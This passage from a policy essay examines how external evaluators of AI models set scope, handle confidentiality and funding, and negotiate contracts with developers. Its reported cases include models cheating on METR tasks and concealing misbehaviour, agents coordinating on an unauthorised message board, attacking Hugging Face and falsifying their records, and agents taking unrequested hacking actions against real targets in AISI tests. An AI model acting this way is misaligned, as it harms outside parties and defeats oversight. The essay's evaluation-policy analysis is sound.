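| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The same behaviour therefore gives a time horizon shorter than 20 hours under the first rule, longer than 20 hours under the second and exactly 20 hours under the third.

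Any one of METR's three figures would have misled readers on its own. According to Transformer, the lowest, 11.3 hours, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. But that figure may be too low, because a model may take a shortcut through a task that it could have solved honestly. In the highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, getting hold of an answer counts as proof that the model could have worked it out. The middle figure leaves out the cheating attempts, so METR had no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the figure's interval is more than five years of full-time work.

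Applying the usual rule to every model doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that cheats more loses more marks. A low score could then mean that the model is less capable or that it cheats more often.

METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't far ahead of existing ones and couldn't fully automate AI research. A government that had commissioned the measurement would need to know that this judgment was based mainly on evidence other than the measurement, some of it from the developer.

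A single estimate with a range is often enough. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR could use it to support a judgement of low risk.

Cheating is now common enough that evaluators should expect it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get around the rules. AISI reads transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results. It believes no model has successfully cheated in those results, though it can't rule out cheating it failed to notice. This check is part of the assigned work, as is resolving the mismatch in the biology case.

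While testing the model's abilities, METR also learned from its own observations, and from incidents OpenAI described, that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed this, but said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning, counting visible misbehaviour can't settle whether a model is safe. METR couldn't answer that question, and thinks that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

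### How two days at OpenAI became six

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models in their analysis.

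On 29 July, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was a good question, although it could have helped OpenAI shift blame to the test. The test's creators estimated that about 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

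The agreement excluded several other subjects, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR had wanted independent investigators to examine root causes. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

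The seven questions stayed the same throughout, while the time and the evidence grew.

| Time at OpenAI | Evidence | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; all 1.2 million message-board entries arrived late on the last day | Too little to be confident |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had selected it | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
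| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | The data covered a little over 90% of activity on the message board |

In their first draft, the researchers warned that they didn't know how complete their data was, and OpenAI invited them back. Before the second visit, they proposed a much broader set of data but offered to manage without it if they could say in their report what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, which was faster. When the researchers warned in their second draft that most of the activity might be missing, OpenAI repeated the analysis, found that the transcripts covered about 30% of it, and collected a larger set.

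OpenAI could have refused each time. The researchers' main leverage was probably the draft, since OpenAI had agreed that they could publicly describe the scope of their work, although it could redact other information. A company might well prefer to provide more transcripts rather than have researchers report that most were missing.

The extra days changed the answers to the set questions. On the third visit, the researchers found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and it bears directly on whether agents hid their actions. The researchers also learned that a name they had taken for a phase of a joint project belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. Some errors probably remain, because the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Its judgement was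 often poor, and copies of it had taken part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the excluded subjects, but they needed only a footnote to pass on what they had heard about one of them. Several OpenAI researchers had told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a broader pattern.

An external evaluator could similarly let a government choose between getting more evidence and accepting a report that states what evidence is missing. Getting more evidence might require the developer's agreement as well as more money. But in this case, one company controlled both the questions and the data, so a single decision was enough.

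### Actions that nobody requested

AISI's discovery in July 2026 was more accidental. Its staff were comparing a new simulated computer network with an existing one by running hacking challenges on both, testing seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its research systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that staff reviewing the runs found ten in which AI agents had taken actions on the live internet that nobody had requested and that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

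Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so that it could measure the most the models could do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also took unrequested actions when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake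 doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

AISI had set out to compare two tests of hacking ability. The incident raised the different question of whether a model will exceed its instructions when a task is hard. AISI chooses its own work, so it did not need permission to pursue that question. In September it published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, would launch attacks that no one had requested, and in October a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

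The September test was much safer because other models simulated the results of everything the agents did, so the agents could not reach a real network. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the agents faced difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by chance. AISI found that Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

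OpenAI's own tests had produced more favourable results. The company reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be correct, because ordinary coding work seldom resembles a nearly impossible hacking challenge. A government that had asked only about ordinary work would have received a reassuring answer. AISI may have known which conditions to test partly because it had already seen a model misbehave in similar ones.

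### Which of the four positions can handle these findings

All four positions allow an evaluator to deal with a finding that changes the answer to the question it was asked. Even an evaluator that answers only the government's questions has to say that a time horizon is 11 hours or over 270 hours depending on the scoring, or that it has seen only 30% of the activity. It may still lack the time or data to resolve the problem. An evaluator that negotiated its questions in advance can have the same difficulty, as the researchers at OpenAI did, so the parties should also agree on how it can ask for more time or evidence.

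An evaluator limited to a fixed list of questions can at most report a new one, not investigate it. AISI didn't anticipate that agents would use their internet access to target real people, and a contractor negotiating the scope in advance probably wouldn't have either.

A reserved share suits a modest first investigation, such as a week spent searching existing transcripts for similar behaviour to see whether a strange run was unique. Designing a new simulation, as AISI did, would probably cost more than most reserves. An evaluator that chooses all its own questions could build one, but only if it had enough money and access left. A contractor with less of both could use a small reserve to find out whether the concern is real, then ask the commissioner to order a larger study. None of these evaluations tested that arrangement.

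When a test is affecting outsiders, the evaluator has to act before anyone discusses scope. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report, it notified GitHub, a website for software developers where some of the activity had taken place.

### Searches that found nothing

An evaluator that spends three days on a suspicion and finds nothing has little reason to publish the result, so questions that evaluators pursue on their own initiative look more productive than they are.

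A negative result is more likely to be published if it answers a question the evaluators were asked, because somebody wanted the answer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. They also noticed that two Claude models frequently refused to take part, which affects the original question because a model can't sabotage a task it declines.

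The researchers at OpenAI were unusually open about disappointing searches. Wijk and colleagues list 12 automated searches of their full set of transcripts. One looked for agents that planned to manipulate their own recorded reasoning to fool the test's scorer, and found no evidence of it. Another looked for agents that tried to warn a human, and found at most six that briefly considered it and none that did it. For three of the other searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis. An extra question can therefore take a lot of an evaluator's time even when the search is automated.

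One investigation can't show how often it is worth pursuing questions that evaluators weren't asked to answer. AISI says it is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. That audit could provide a first estimate if AISI also publishes how many searches found nothing.

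## How confidentiality and money affect the choice

An evaluator with permission to add a question may still be unable to answer it or to share the answer. In the biology case, the evaluator wants to know why the model does badly on exam-style questions that it answers well for volunteers. Limited access, secrecy requirements, lack of time or an uncooperative developer could make it hard for the evaluator to find the reason or report it.

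The explanation is probably in the model's training, so the evaluator would like to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. A commission to measure uplift would normally cover only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, sells this kind of work, but the point seems right for most questions about how a behaviour began. The commissioner may not be able to provide the checkpoints. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the company's agreements with American and British government testers are voluntary, so those governments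 can't give an evaluator access that they don't have themselves.

An evaluator with enough access may find an answer it can't publish. The cause of the model's behavior might be a training method that the developer treats as a trade secret, or the clearest evidence might be a transcript that explains how to grow a dangerous virus.

Somebody also has to pay for the extra days, and evaluators can run short of time even for the work they agreed to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, although AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope and ended up with only four days, so spending one day on an unexplained mismatch would have used a quarter of its time.

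Finally, adding a question may annoy a developer whose help the evaluator will need again. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had acknowledged a similar concern. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They had taken no payment from OpenAI, so an evaluator can feel this pressure without being paid by the developer.

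### What Article 78 keeps secret

In the EU, the basic rule on confidentiality is Article 78 of the AI Act. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an expert who evaluates a model for the Commission. They must handle what they learn in a way that protects:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
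- the effective application of the Act, particularly inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The protection for trade secrets has exceptions under the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. An evaluator that relied on that exception would take a large legal risk, especially if the model was dangerous but the developer had done nothing wrong.

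Article 78 doesn't make every finding secret. Reporting that the model gave worse answers when a question looked like an exam reveals almost nothing about how the developer built the model, but describing the training method responsible probably would reveal some of that. A scope statement should also be fairly safe. Saying that nobody tested for hacking ability gives away no trade secret, though it might occasionally reveal what a government is worried about.

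The article also affects added questions more directly, because it requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and using their powers. The Commission could reasonably say that it needs to know whether the model can tell it is being tested in order to trust the biology result, but it would find it harder to justify requesting hacking data in the same evaluation.

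Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Commission would probably pass this duty on to its contractors. If so, an evaluator that saw a similar mismatch in next year's model might no longer have this year's transcripts to compare. The evaluator would do better to run cheap searches for odd behaviour before the evaluation closes than to rely on returning to the files later.

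Under Article 78, the Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The article also doesn't limit the Commission's ability to issue warnings. AISI and CAISI test models but don't regulate them, so it's unclear whether the Commission could share findings with them this way. The article gives contractors no right to send anything to another government.

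### Why governments and evaluators hide their tests

Governments have good reasons to keep tests private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED) for the international network of government institutes, recommends openness by default but lists what evaluators should withhold. Questions about weapons may contain the instructions that the evaluator hopes the model won't give. A record of successful jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, would show an attacker what to type. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers.

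ISED suggests that evaluators hold back a large part of a test set, because developers could use the released part to generate similar practice material. Evaluators can still publish how they made and checked the questions, along with invented examples. In the biology case, the evaluator could say that it compared exam wording with volunteers' wording, and show one pair of harmless questions. Publishing all the pairs would show the developer which cues the model was responding to, and the developer could then train away the difference on those questions without fixing the underlying behaviour.

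Evaluators need to hide some things from developers as well as from the public. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) formalize this problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The developer and the evaluator each have a private set of information they want to keep from the other and a required set they need from the other. A mutual privacy problem arises when each side's required set overlaps with the other's private set.

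The biology evaluation would probably have this problem. The evaluator needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the developer wants to keep secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its exam questions secret. The developer may not need to read the questions, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluator work.

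An own-initiative question makes this worse, because a developer has more reason to watch an evaluator that may depart from the plan. By watching, the developer learns what the evaluator suspects. If the evaluator suspects that the model behaves differently when it is being tested, the developer could adjust the model before the evaluator has finished.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer could supply a different version of its model for a test without needing such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

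There is a serious argument for sharing evaluators' methods with the developer. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing their methods. They add that greater independence may justify letting evaluators rediscover a few things the developer already knows.

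Possible remedies include cryptography, secure hardware and a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. The first two aren't ready. In one demonstration with secure hardware, the evaluator could run only a benchmark, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture. An intermediary needs no new technology, and a government commissioner could plausibly be one. The Commission can already order a developer to stop logging testers' activity, which most evaluators can't get by asking. The evaluator would still want a way to check that the developer had complied.

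### Who may read a finding

ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details to fix a fault. For the mismatch in the biology case, the public might get one cautious sentence, another country's institute the test method, and the developer the transcripts. ISED's advice covers what is sensible to share, but it doesn't give a contractor permission to share it, and the commissioner may want to make each of these decisions itself.

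Telling the developer can be urgent. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further work they combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI describes its relationship with CAISI as one of rapid feedback and repair. If CAISI had hired a contractor to do the same work and allowed it to report only to the commissioner, the repair would have had to wait until an official passed on the finding.

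METR has tried an arrangement that lets companies keep non-public information out of a public report but doesn't let them approve METR's judgement about the risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

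For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, by contrast, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post. A communications team protects a company's reputation as well as its secrets. METR still published three very different estimates and much unflattering material about cheating, so the review evidently allowed criticism, but readers can't know whether a blunter version existed.

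### What developers' contracts allow

The best-documented terms on publication come from contracts between evaluators and developers rather than from government commissions, and a government may want to keep quite different things confidential. But a developer could demand similar terms before giving a government's contractor access to test its model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with external testers. Evaluators may use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Results count as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released the model by the planned publication date. An evaluator that finds something alarming before a release may therefore be unable to publish it until afterward, when it can no longer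 affect the decision to release the model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review.

The same excerpts would limit an evaluator's later work for a government. Suppose OpenAI hires an evaluator in March, and the evaluator notices that an unreleased model recognises tests. In June, a government pays the same evaluator to study the same model. One excerpt allows the use of confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI, so the evaluator couldn't tell the government what it saw or use that knowledge to choose a question. It would have to discover the behaviour again. Another excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, but a ministry's request without legal force wouldn't qualify. Most of the confidentiality duties in that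 excerpt end after two years, but not for trade secrets.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom to publish findings from embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

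Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The companies were worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposed safeguard was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, which creates the mutual privacy problem. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare models and reduce the evaluators' income.

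Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

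These replies confirm part of the story, since Anthropic does claim a right of approval over newcomers, the evaluators with the least power to object. The main claim about strict control is based on unnamed sources, although Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how such a review can work. OpenAI removed non-public information. The METR and Redwood researchers said that they had also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. Changes of emphasis are harder to judge than a blacked-out line because readers can't see where they were made. The German study of forensic experts suggests that clients can influence such changes.

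### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms that affect its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; access tied to four agreed claims |
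| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

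METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wanted to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Within that scope, METR can decide what to search for and change course as results come in. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, still depends on agreeing a scope.

Apollo's agreement deals more with reporting. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

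Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it would also have blocked the Hugging Face report's footnote about earlier message boards, unless OpenAI had confirmed it or the investigators had found independent evidence.

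OpenAI says these limits exist because it has to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments, and because nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

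Critics mainly object that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks such conversations matter because outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which would probably discourage a nervous employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the outside team.

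The objection most relevant to scope came from Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him. He said embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak and two colleagues who also lost their jobs had seen the negotiations from inside the company, though they may be angry with it. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access and scope during his last week there.

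Most government contracts are for a specific job, so Korbak's standard would rule out most of them. That seems too strict for a study of whether novices gain from a model, which can be useful without access to anyone's messages. The standard is more convincing for questions about the developer's own conduct. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, and an evaluator with a narrow technical task is unlikely to come across the answer.

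Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise, which the two organisations intend to follow with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Starting small can build trust on both sides, but it can also leave the first report without a clear answer. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. If that account is accurate, Apollo's right to describe the limits will matter a great deal, because they may be among its main findings.

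### Who pays evaluators

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment.

Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest but can leave several others. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

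Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for the opposite policy. Apollo generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. An evaluator that can charge for extra days to work on own-initiative questions doesn't have to find a donor for them. But the customer then decides whether to buy those days.

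An evaluator's other financial ties to a developer can be larger than its fee. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. That is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has an unusually strong reason not to offend that developer.

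Charities have paid for much of the work that developers don't fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider charitable funding too small and unpredictable to support the field. They propose that the leading AI companies each pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, so a single contribution could be five times CAISI's annual budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the evaluators, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Evaluators that worked with only one company would have to rotate.

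Such a fund could pay for work on questions that no single customer wants answered. But it would depend on voluntary contributions at first, and a large contributor that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which might benefit from the money, but the proposal addresses a real gap.

### Working for governments and developers at once

The same organisation may work for both governments and AI companies. SecureBio builds biological tests for the AI Office and CAISI, and it tested Astra for OpenAI before release. This overlap is hard to avoid. According to NPR, there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, expects that anyone with enough expertise will have come into contact with people at the companies.

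Governments benefit from the overlap. An evaluator that has tested five companies' models knows what normal behaviour looks like, so it will recognise an odd result sooner. It has also learned how to get useful access from a reluctant developer.

The main drawback of such an evaluator is that it may avoid some questions. It may honestly answer every question the commissioner sets, since the commissioner will notice a missing answer, but nobody will notice if it doesn't raise a question of its own. If investigating whether the model recognised the tests in the biology case would embarrass a developer that provides half its income, the evaluator can decide that this is out of scope, and may sincerely believe it. The EU's independence criteria for experts take account of recent contracts with developers, but they apply when the Commission appoints the expert and don't show which questions an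 evaluator chose not to ask.

Confidentiality also separates the two kinds of work. An evaluator can't use a government's secret questions in a test for a developer, and terms like OpenAI's prohibit it from using a developer's secrets to choose questions for the government's test. The evaluator could assign different staff to each client, but in an organisation of ten people, that might leave nobody in the biology team who understands both the model and the threat.

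### What changes when a government pays

| Constraint | When a developer commissions the work | When a government commissions it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Developer | Government |
| Payment | Developer, a donor or nobody | Government |
| Access to the model | Developer decides | Developer usually decides, but the Commission can compel it |
| Control over publication | Developer, at least over confidential information | Government, and possibly the developer too |
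| Dangerous information | Evaluator withholds it | Evaluator withholds it, and the government may classify it |
| Customer it can't afford to lose | Developer | Government, and any developer that is also a client |

The developer may keep some control over publication even when it isn't paying for the evaluation. If it gives access voluntarily, it can ask the evaluator to sign its own confidentiality agreement first. The evaluator would then need permission from both the commissioning body and the developer to publish an unexpected finding. Where the law compels access, the Commission is much better placed to refuse such terms, although Article 78 still protects the developer's trade secrets.

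Governments also have reasons for secrecy that companies lack. A company will rarely object to a finding about its competitor, but a government might if the finding complicates a trade negotiation or contradicts a minister. The government may be able to classify the result, and the evaluator might then not even be free to say what it had tested. Apollo's right to explain OpenAI's redactions has no obvious equivalent in government work. When administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, CAISI went on testing. A contractor in that position would have had little choice but to do the same or give up the work.

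An invented example shows how dependence on one customer affects what a question costs an evaluator. Three evaluators each earn €1 million a year. Each is considering a question that would take 15 days of unbilled staff time, at €1,000 a day, and carry a 3% chance of losing one customer.

| Evaluator's income | Customer it might lose | Staff cost | Expected loss of income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
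| €800,000 from one developer, €200,000 from a government | The developer | €15,000 | €24,000 | €39,000 |
| €1 million from one government | The government | €15,000 | €30,000 | €45,000 |
| €200,000 from each of five governments | One of the governments | €15,000 | €6,000 | €21,000 |

The second evaluator takes no money from developers, but it has the most to lose from an unwelcome question. If the commissioner paid for the 15 days, that would remove only a third of the evaluator's cost. The third evaluator has the most freedom, as long as the other governments don't react when one takes offence. Few real evaluators could copy it, because few governments buy this work and some will want their contractors to work for no other government.

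## Contract terms that would settle the scope

An evaluator that wants protection for its own questions has to get it in the contract, because no law provides it. Several groups have published proposals that a contract could borrow from, but most concern evaluations agreed with a developer, so they apply to government commissions only by analogy.

### Published proposals on scope

More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum has twelve member organisations, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for the evaluator Transluce, according to NPR. The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They also include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI, whose organisations could get more work if developers followed the letter.

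The Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, "for the purposes of their evaluations". Whoever defines those purposes can therefore still narrow the access, and the letter contains no procedure for defining or changing them. The letter does offer some protection to an evaluator that finds something unexpected. It says developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for discovering unflattering information, and should let them speak to the company's board without a filter. It also says evaluators should be able to publish the terms of their work, which would let outsiders see how narrow it was.

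The letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's standard, as a starting point. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) quotes the standard's requirement for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". That wording ties access to the question being evaluated, so an evaluator that adds a question may have to negotiate access again.

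*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator.

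Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases the evaluation's questions on the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo stands to gain from this kind of work. The day before it published the principles, it announced that it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point, and they cover only the risk that models covertly work against their developers.

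The wording of a claim can determine how much freedom the evaluator has. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a claim from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Under that claim, an evaluator could investigate almost any suspicious behaviour. If the claim were that models had passed a particular subversion test, the evaluator could check little besides the test. Developers also won't make claims about dangers that nobody has thought of.

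The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has reported on how its members use outside assessors. Assessors may confirm the developer's work, test its conclusions with methods they choose, or supply missing expertise under "well-defined scopes of work". The association wants them to receive only the minimum information necessary. OpenAI similarly thinks developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

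Even so, parts of the developers' report support a flexible scope. It says that repeating a test can reveal a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, which closely resembles the biology case. It also acknowledges that people who attack a model freely can find weaknesses that tests agreed in advance might miss. These points deserve some weight because they come from developers, who have an interest in keeping evaluations narrow.

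Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely more on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, and at the top level they can rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. An evaluator and the commissioner could agree on a level as well as a list of questions, so that both know how far the evaluator should check the developer's statements.

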